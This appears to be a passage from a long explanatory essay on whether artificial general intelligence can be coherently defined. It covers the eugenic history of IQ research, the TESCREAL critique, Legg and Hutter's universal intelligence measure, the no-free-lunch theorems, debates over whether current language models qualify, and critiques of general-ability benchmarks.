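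Several signers had helped to shape the study of g. Jensen and Eysenck had defended g against Thomson's sampling theory, and Schmidt and Hunter had reviewed the evidence on IQ and job performance. Raymond Cattell and John Carroll also signed. Not every signer was a psychologist; Garrett Hardin was an ecologist. ZenosTortoise, a forum user, noticed Bubeck quoting the same definition in a talk and started a thread. According to the thread, the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, reported that 20 of the signers, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a long-standing backer of eugenic research.

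Few psychologists dispute the editorial's claim that average scores differed by race in 1994. It is less clear whether the gap was closing. William Dickens and James Flynn calculated in 2006 that Black Americans had gained between four and seven points on white Americans since 1972, but Jensen and another signer, Philippe Rushton, rejected the calculation. The claim that the tests are unbiased is also still disputed, for the reasons Millsap gave.

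The idea that genes explain the gap has held up worst. An American Psychological Association task force, which Gottfredson cites as confirming her statement, wrote in 1996 that no direct evidence supported a genetic explanation. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* also rejects the idea.

The genetic reading does not follow from the scores, for two reasons. First, genes can account for differences within groups without accounting for differences between them. Suppose a gardener sows two handfuls of mixed seed from the same sack, one in rich soil and one in poor. The soil is uniform within each bed, so the differences in height there are genetic, but the difference between the beds is due entirely to the soil. The editorial itself warns against this mistake. Second, changes in people's surroundings raised average IQ by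 15 points, the size of the gap in the editorial, over about fifty years in the twentieth century.

Hanna later recalled that the Microsoft paper contained the reference until Bender pointed it out on social media. Deleting it would remove an embarrassment but leave the experiments unchanged. Bubeck and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, and a reader can judge the results without knowing who signed the 1994 statement. The citation had, however, given the false impression that their definition was the consensus of a profession.

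### Cattell, Carroll and the newer definition

Hendrycks and colleagues had a better reason to cite psychologists, because they based the structure of their 2025 definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of mental abilities. In a podcast episode that December, Hanna and Bender (2025) looked into the psychologists the model is named after. Hanna, who said that psychometrics was not her field and that Wikipedia was only a starting place, found a section there on Cattell's views on race and eugenics. Cattell's critics William Tucker and Barry Mehler describe "Beyondism", a religion he devised that drew its morality from science. According to Tucker, Cattell thanked prominent white supremacists in the preface to his book about it. Carroll's Wikipedia page doesn't mention eugenics, but it does mention that he signed the editorial.

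"Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist," Bender said. The remark fits Cattell but not John Horn, who did not sign the public statement (the Horn on the list is Joseph, of the University of Texas) and who thought psychologists could do without g altogether. Carroll did sign it, but his signature is little evidence about the quality of his statistical work. Psychologists can also check the evidence for Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence without accepting his politics, and those who detest his politics have done so.

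Bender and Hanna reply with a more interesting objection than the one about biographies. Hanna says that ranking minds would still be "a eugenicist project" even if none of these people had had eugenic ties, and that splitting intelligence into ten parts makes no difference if someone then adds the parts into one number.

### What does "The TESCREAL bundle" claim?

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres try to explain why so many organisations treat building AGI as an obvious goal. They argue that much of the motivation is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They trace the link through seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises the article and gives the main figures.

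| Ideology | Central idea | Some of the people named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to upgrade their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake humans and transform the world | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
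| Cosmism | Sentient AIs and uploaded minds should spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything happening today | William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

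The article combines claims about ideas, about people and about attitudes, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim about ideas is that the ambition to breed better humans became an ambition to engineer them, and then to build something better than humans. Galton hoped to produce a gifted race through "judicious marriages". In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society, wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and he called this belief transhumanism. Gebru and Torres see a second wave of eugenics in the late twentieth century, when new genetic techniques made enhancement a matter of personal choice.

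Transhumanism does descend from eugenics, but it matters a great deal whether the people affected have a choice. A woman who chooses to take a drug to live longer is in a different position from Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilized against her will in 1927. Opponents of the newer eugenics answer that free choices can still widen inequality and stigmatize disabled people.

Transhumanism is harder to link to AGI. A computer program doesn't change anyone's heredity, and the goal of AGI is older than the transhumanist movement. A group of American researchers proposed in 1955 to work towards machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley's essay and more than thirty before the first organised group of modern transhumanists. Gebru and Torres reply that the field's grand promises failed and that researchers then avoided such promises for decades. The people who revived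 the goal in the 2000s included Goertzel, whose stated aim was "transhuman AGI", and others from the seven movements. This account of the revival is plausible, but it doesn't show that the goal came from eugenics.

The claim about people is the best documented. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder in the effective altruism movement, granted OpenAI $30 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic. But employees don't all share their donors' beliefs, and members of this small circle have tried to stop one another. Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent AGI. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Max Tegmark belongs to the same circle, published the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Since the same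 ideology can lead people to build AGI or to try to ban it, it doesn't explain much about why companies build it.

To support the claim about attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages from the extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for IQs above 120. Both examples are disturbing, and the second is a fairly pure case of treating IQ as human worth. But they concern a mailing list thirty years ago and one metric within effective altruism. Someone would have to survey AI engineers to find out what they believe now. Globaia notes that many AI researchers are unaware of the seven ideologies.

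Other writers have criticized the TESCREAL category itself. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label helps us understand Silicon Valley. Brennan objects, for example, that Torres blames these movements for repugnant thought experiments, such as whether one person's torture could be better than a tiny discomfort for an immense number of people, when moral philosophers of all kinds use such cases. The warning by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues against treating AGI's supporters as uniform is more persuasive because they share many of Gebru and Torres's worries.

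### Can a bad origin discredit a concept?

Someone who rejects a claim merely because of where it came from commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). Statistical methods, for example, are sound even though eugenicists developed many of them. Galton developed correlation while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher devised much of what students now learn in a first statistics course. The critics know this history, since *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a resource page at Gebru's institute, DAIR, links to an article about it by Aubrey Clayton.

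The critics would lose some of their own evidence if an origin in eugenics were enough to refute a method. Cave cites a study that found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields that prize "brilliance", a kind of statistical finding that Galton and Pearson made possible. Shalizi's case against g uses factor analysis, which comes from Spearman. Cave explicitly avoids the fallacy of judging an idea by its origin. He writes that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", takes no position on whether general intelligence is sound science, and calls it "quixotic" to suggest that people give up the word "intelligence".

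The history of a belief can still weaken the case for it without showing that it is false. A clock that stopped last week may happen to show the right time, but it is no longer evidence of the time. Terman's and Brigham's racial conclusions have the same problem. Terman announced his finding before the experiments, and Brigham explained away the evidence that didn't suit him, so they would probably have reached the same conclusions whatever the truth was. Once Brigham withdrew his analysis, nothing in the army data supported the ranking.

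The remedy for an unreliable source is to check its claims against independent evidence. Many people have done this for the correlation between mental tests, including Warne and Burningham with their non-Western data, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Terman's honesty. Neither does the evidence that an AI system can write a contract or lay out a circuit board, since a buyer can check that directly.

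A definition, unlike a belief, can't be true or false, but a suspect history can undermine confidence that it picks out something important. Defenders of AGI can reply that some definitions owe little or nothing to IQ. The best known is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which comes from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward) rather than from tests of people.

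AI researchers' definitions of intelligence are less independent of psychology than they look. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recounts that Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 earlier definitions into their one-sentence definition. Their collection includes the definition from Gottfredson's editorial. Chollet sorts AI researchers' ideas of intelligence into skill at particular tasks and the ability to acquire new skills, and observes that these correspond to Cattell's crystallized and fluid intelligence. Still, the idea of an agent that reaches its goals in many settings would survive without the psychologists' definitions.

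Definitions based on work are further removed from intelligence testing. OpenAI's charter compares machines with people at paid jobs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe two similar definitions. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an employment test in which programs must do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. These definitions have their own faults, but none comes from Terman. An objection based on the history of IQ therefore applies only to the definitions that use IQ research, not to AGI in general.

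### Is it wrong to rank minds at all?

Hanna and Bender's main objection, that it is wrong to place minds on a single scale, doesn't depend on Galton or the history of eugenics. They apply it to the first sentence of Hendrycks and colleagues' abstract, which mentions a gap between today's AI and human-level cognition. Bender argues that a gap presupposes a scale on which both have a position, and that the phrase "well-educated adult" implies that education moves people up that scale.

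Eugenicists ranked people by a score and treated the ranking as a measure of what people deserved. These two steps are easy to confuse. Binet's test also ranked children, at least into those who needed extra help and those who didn't, but its purpose was to get help to the children who needed it. The state of Virginia used Buck's score to help get her sterilised. The two cases differed in what officials proposed to do with the score, which suggests that the main wrong is inferring people's worth from their scores. Gottfredson's editorial, for all its faults, states that the tests measure neither character nor creativity.

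Hanna and Bender could fairly answer that such disclaimers have a poor record. Terman and Brigham went from scoring people to judging their worth, and this was no accident, because a single number makes that step easy by leaving nothing else to consider. Gould, in a passage that Cave quotes, described the result as ranking people "in a single series of worthiness". This is a good reason to be careful with any overall score for people.

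Scoring machines is different, since a language model that scores 57% loses no rights, but the scale still has implications for people. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten equally weighted abilities is auditory processing, so a profoundly deaf historian would fall short of the 100% they require for general intelligence. They would no doubt reply that they built the scale for AI systems and would never apply it to her. But the phrase "general intelligence" suggests something that she has and the machine lacks, and on their scale neither has it.

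Publishing the ten scores without adding them up would remove most of the difficulty. Hanna objects to the sum, and an engineer who wants to know whether a system can store memories can check the separate score for that. The drawback is that people who want to announce a percentage of the way to AGI would no longer have one.

### Old assumptions in new definitions

The testing era may also influence AI through assumptions that people no longer notice. *Making Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to IQ tests and AI benchmarks. Researchers who study intelligence must first decide which abilities, and whose, count as intelligence. Warne and Burningham hoped to avoid the problem by studying only g, whose boundaries they consider a matter of "statistical observation". But a statistical method can't establish why its result is worth studying. Someone also has to choose which tests to analyze,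 and a set of vocabulary and number puzzles reflects a different view of the mind from one that includes calming a frightened child.

The newer AGI definition inherits a similar choice. Its ten abilities include mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge and speed. They don't include creativity, leadership or altruism, which the psychologist Ian Deary, quoted by Cave, lists among the valuable things that intelligence tests leave out. Schools and armies needed tests that an examiner could give quickly and mark consistently, which favours short questions with right answers. A list of abilities taken from those tests reflects the same preference. Hendrycks and colleagues can defend their list as the best-supported account of human mental abilities, but it is limited to the kinds of ability that the tests covered.

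Physical skill is a harder case. Aristotle placed people who work with their minds above people who work with their bodies, and both "Levels of AGI" and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leave bodily skill out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the omission in "Levels of AGI" mysterious, because physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. Inherited snobbery would explain it, but so would the fact that AI companies mostly sell software and are likely to define AGI as something they can build. Goertzel liked the association with g but still took up the coffee-making test, which no machine can pass without a body, so evidently not everyone in the field follows the old assumptions.

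Cave also suggests that loud praise of intelligence by AI's leaders helps to keep women and Black people out. Besides the study of academic fields, he cites a 2010 experiment in which managers favoured men over equally good women more strongly when their organisation's culture emphasised merit. He also notes that women held only about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft. The two studies make his suggestion credible, but neither tests the link to the history of IQ, and Cave presents it as a hypothesis.

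His account of worries about jobs has held up less well. In 2020 he suggested that people feared for lawyers and other professionals partly because they associated intelligence with the professional class, while automation was more likely to hurt people who were already marginalised. But GPT-6 Astra's work on tax returns is enough to explain why an accountant might worry, without reference to Aristotle.

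## Can "general" be given a precise meaning?

No real system will be totally general, as Goertzel admitted, so a useful definition has to specify how general a system must be and over what range of tasks. Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to do this mathematically.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a measure that scores an agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, by how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

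The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The Σ adds up a term for every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one with a 3-bit program counts for 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program for 1/32.

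Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite score. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can think that simple explanations are usually right and still doubt that success in simple environments should count for more.

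The measure does rank some programs sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they thought people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs.

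Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the right value indefinitely without anyone knowing how close it is.

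*Universal Intelligence* defends its definition of intelligence by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, and no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness by the checks instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a fair reply, because a definition can be precise even if people can only estimate whether something meets it.

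### A ranking that depends on the computer

A more serious problem would remain even if someone could compute K, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can simulate a maze with a much shorter program than a language without one. The formula therefore assumes a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs all the programs.

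Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a market. On the first machine, K is 3 for the maze and 5 for the market. On the second machine, the values are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the market | Total on the first machine | Total on the second machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

On the first machine, A's total is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, so A counts as more intelligent than B. On the second machine, B's total is far higher than A's, although neither agent has changed.

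K is an exponent in this formula, so the choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight. A translation program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, and switching machines never changes K by more than the translator's length. But a translator of only 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Computer scientists usually regard the choice of machine as harmless because a few extra bits hardly matter in tasks such as compressing a large file.

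Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be. In one case they constructed, 99.9% of the weight goes to a single environment, where one first move leads to the highest reward for ever and the other leads to none, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on that move. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among its merits.

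These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say people should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard computer still leaves someone to choose that computer. So the formula gives "general" an exact meaning once someone has decided how much each environment matters, and nobody has settled that by mathematics alone.

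### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997, show that no method is better than any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Weighting all problems equally may seem neutral, but it gives no way to rank methods by how general they are.

Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets exactly four right, because each opening pair has two possible endings and the rule has to pick one.

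Now suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 40% of the time and the other six strings share the remaining 20%. The program that repeats the second digit is now right about 87% of the time, and its rival about 13%. The theorems rule out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but they allow broad ability in a world with regularities, such as ours. Legg and Hutter gave essentially this answer to critics who cited the theorems against them, since their formula doesn't weight environments equally.

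*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun co-wrote, nevertheless cites the theorem against any definition that covers everything computable. It also argues that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if all the tasks counted equally, but under Legg and Hutter's weights, a finite number of environments contributes nearly all of the score.

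Specialisation still has advantages. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because other agents start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. But Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the word "general" in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are specialists: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves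 in memory.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory". He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers. People's limits at chess impressed him less than their having invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

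LeCun and his co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, there are 2^1024 possible rules for turning ten yes-or-no answers into one yes-or-no verdict. That number has 309 digits, and nobody could learn more than a vanishing fraction of the rules. But nearly all of them have no pattern, and the shortest way to state one is to list its verdict for all 1,024 combinations of answers, so people lose nothing by failing to learn them.

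Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run today's learning programs, so it would count as general too. In a reader comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes the related point that a universal computer can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and a slower machine may well be less intelligent. Hassabis himself evidently wants more than this kind of universality. In January 2026, a month after comparing AI models to Turing machines, he said at Davos that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

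LeCun and his co-authors also argue that a definition of AGI that covers every task sets an unachievable goal, while one that covers fewer tasks isn't general. They expect opponents to call this a quibble about words, and they reply that a mistaken idea of generality encourages researchers to settle for copying people. That is a reasonable worry about the goal, but the argument works only if "general" means "universal", which it doesn't in ordinary English. A general hospital, for example, is general relative to the illnesses its patients commonly have.

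*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality in this relative way, as a model's average score over a range of tasks, with each task weighted by how likely it is to come up. Suppose the imagined office system scores 0.9 at drafting contracts and 0 at repairing boilers, because it has no body. Its generality is 0.81 for a law firm whose tasks are 90% contracts and 10% boiler repairs, and 0.18 for a landlord whose tasks are 20% contracts and 80% boiler repairs.

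Dhar and colleagues warn that an average can mislead, because two models with the same average may fail differently, one only at the hardest tasks and the other at trivial ones. They therefore also measure how a model's success falls as tasks get harder. This approach doesn't assume a hidden quantity called intelligence, so the objections to g don't apply to it. It also makes generality a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also want generality to be graded. They criticised "Levels of AGI" for sorting systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task.

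### Chollet's alternative: learning new skills

Chollet objects to any measure of intelligence based on performance. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at a known task without making it any better at unfamiliar ones.

He defines intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The calculation accounts for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it had) and generalization difficulty (how different the new situations are from the practice). Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, unless its programmer built in a winning strategy.

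Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, give a good reason for separating learning from knowledge. Nobody considers a competent adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never encountered. A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it hasn't encountered the material, and the score is the same either way. But applying Chollet's definition requires knowing how much practice a system has had, and outsiders usually can't tell because companies rarely publish their training data.

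Fast learners score somewhat higher under Legg and Hutter's formula, because a slow learner collects less reward while it is learning. But the formula does not account for how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet's definition also requires someone to choose the scope of tasks. He limits the scope to tasks within human experience and accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that he takes this scope for granted.

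### Does a value judgement make a definition incoherent?

Choosing the scope of tasks is one of the value judgements that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find in every definition of AGI. They classify these judgements along several dimensions, including the following:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic worth | Only paid work counts (OpenAI's charter) | Other things that people value count too ("Levels of AGI") |
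| Embodiment | Mental tasks are enough ("Levels of AGI") | The machine must make coffee in a stranger's home (Wozniak) |
| Individual or group | Intelligence belongs to one person or system (most benchmarks) | A firm, or all of humanity, can be intelligent (Bostrom) |
| Means or ends | Intelligence is the ability to reach goals (Legg and Hutter) | It could include judging which goals are worth pursuing |

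The standard a machine has to meet depends on whether it is compared with an individual or a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines both with single people and with the combined intellectual ability of humanity. A system that matched a well-educated adult would fall far short of humanity's combined ability. The choice between individual and group also affects testing, because a developer who examines each system alone may miss harms that arise only when it interacts with people or other systems.

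Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such a machine could be extremely intelligent if intelligence is skill at reaching goals, but it is missing something important if intelligence also includes judging those goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the first definition leads companies towards machines that never question their instructions, and the second towards machines that might refuse them.

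Even people who want a neutral definition make value judgements. "Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind, seeks a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But it rejects Suleyman's money-making test partly because aiming at it might create risks, which is a view about what companies should build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risks.

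They don't regard any of this as a flaw, and health, another thick concept, involves similar choices. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of adults counted as having it from about a third to nearly half. The two thresholds reflect different views of how much risk justifies a diagnosis. Both are coherent, and a nurse can apply either. Confusion would arise if a doctor switched thresholds during an examination, or if a company raised money on a demanding definition of AGI and then declared success on an easier one.

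Some comparisons don't depend on values. People can disagree about whether a marathon runner with diabetes is healthier than an inactive person without it, but a patient who recovers from pneumonia and is otherwise unchanged is healthier on any view. Agent A was better in the maze and agent B in the market, so their ranking depended on the weights, but an agent that scored 0.95 in both would beat A and B whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments, because some environment always rewards one agent and punishes its rival. But an agent can do so across the much smaller range of tasks that people care about.

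The comparison with health is limited because people don't agree on what a general machine is for. Doctors agree about most patients' health partly because they agree on what a heart or a lung does for the body. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people most likely to suffer from AI to have a say, since experts currently set the standards with little input from them. That would make the choice of definition fairer, though it might well produce several definitions.

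### Do current systems already qualify?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that large language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's description of the comment for the University of California, they look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They don't require perfection, a human-like way of thinking or mastery of every task. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but they are still the standard example of general intelligence.

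Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

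By this standard the imagined office system would probably qualify. Its lack of a body wouldn't count against it. Chen and colleagues note that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Slow learning wouldn't disqualify a system either. They argue, contrary to Chollet, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet's point is that skill and intelligence differ.

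The comment doesn't answer LeCun. It mentions the view that not even humans have general intelligence and calls it coherent, but sets it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That description is odd, because LeCun, one of the field's most famous researchers, had defended the view two months earlier.

The philosopher Daniel Story raised a different objection to Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous. They define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and when critics object that language models have no bodies, they reply that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans. But their own definition uses humans as the standard, and Story counts controlling one's movements among human cognitive abilities. They could exclude movement by definition, but that would be a choice about embodiment of the kind that Blili-Hamelin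 and colleagues describe. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to the question itself and points out that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who has OpenAI's charter in mind will take "AGI" to mean a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, which is a much stronger claim.

Other critics doubt that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, imagines a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. He therefore argues that it matters what produces the behaviour, and that people reasonably infer more from a good answer when they know it came from an unaided human brain. Legg and Hutter considered the same example in 2007 and didn't see it as a problem, because they cared only about how well a system works. Maudlin's objection is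 a strong one against calling a machine intelligent because of its answers alone. It has less bearing on whether the machine is general, since the table could cover as many subjects as anyone liked.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models aren't comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, so they can explain its behaviour without assuming intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does. No machine that people fully understand could meet this standard. Humans would also stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had completely explained the brain.

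Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept, for the sake of argument, that performance might be the right kind of evidence. But they question whether passing more tiers shows more of a single ability, since holding a conversation and winning an olympiad medal may draw on different ones. Chen and colleagues can reply that breadth is meant to cover different abilities, but they would still have to show that each test measures the ability it appears to measure.

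## Can any test show how close a system is to AGI?

Most claims of progress towards AGI rest on benchmark scores. As with conversations and olympiad medals, a good score may not show the ability that people read into it. Raji, Bender, Hanna and two colleagues made this case in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), before chatbots became popular. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside. They argue that a benchmark for "general" vision or language has the same fault as the museum, because someone has to choose a finite and rather arbitrary set of things to put in it.

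### How ImageNet and GLUE came to stand for general abilities

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, had 100 times as many pictures as the most popular earlier collections. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". But its categories came from twelve branches of WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The branches included fish, furniture and musical instruments. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that searching the web in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices.

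The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a set of eight or nine English-language tests, selected from 30 proposals that its developers solicited from colleagues. They dropped proposals with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The tests mostly required a program to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. They did not systematically cover negation or what speakers imply without saying it. In January 2021 a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

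Earlier benchmarks were narrower. In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation that closely resembled the jobs people wanted done. A score for "general" ability doesn't correspond to any such job. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting iris flowers but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. An average over both tasks would be hard to interpret.

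A finite test can support a general conclusion. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour on a few roads, and the licence covers every road in the country. This works because the roads on the test resemble the others, and because a government can check whether people who pass go on to drive safely. The strongest part of Raji and colleagues' argument is that GLUE's tasks do not come from any defined range of uses of language, so nobody can say what the tasks are a sample of. Raji and colleagues also conclude that no collection of data can measure general ability, but the driving test makes this doubtful. They still see a use for benchmarks on well-defined tasks. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as test items that probe one skill at a time and close analysis of a system's errors.

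### Benchmarks since 2021

Developers have since moved somewhat towards tests with a definite purpose. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has retired several exam-style tests from its main index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, among its "legacy" evaluations. Five of the nine tests in the current index cover office work and programming, but the company still combines all nine into an "Intelligence Index".

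Some benchmarks still try to measure general ability by collecting questions from many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects, written with the help of over 1,000 experts. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best model scored 8.3% when the exam came out and 48.4% by February 2026. Its full headline suggests that acing the exam might be among the first signs of AGI. The exam covers a much wider range than GLUE, but a model can still answer its questions without being able to do a job in any of the subjects.

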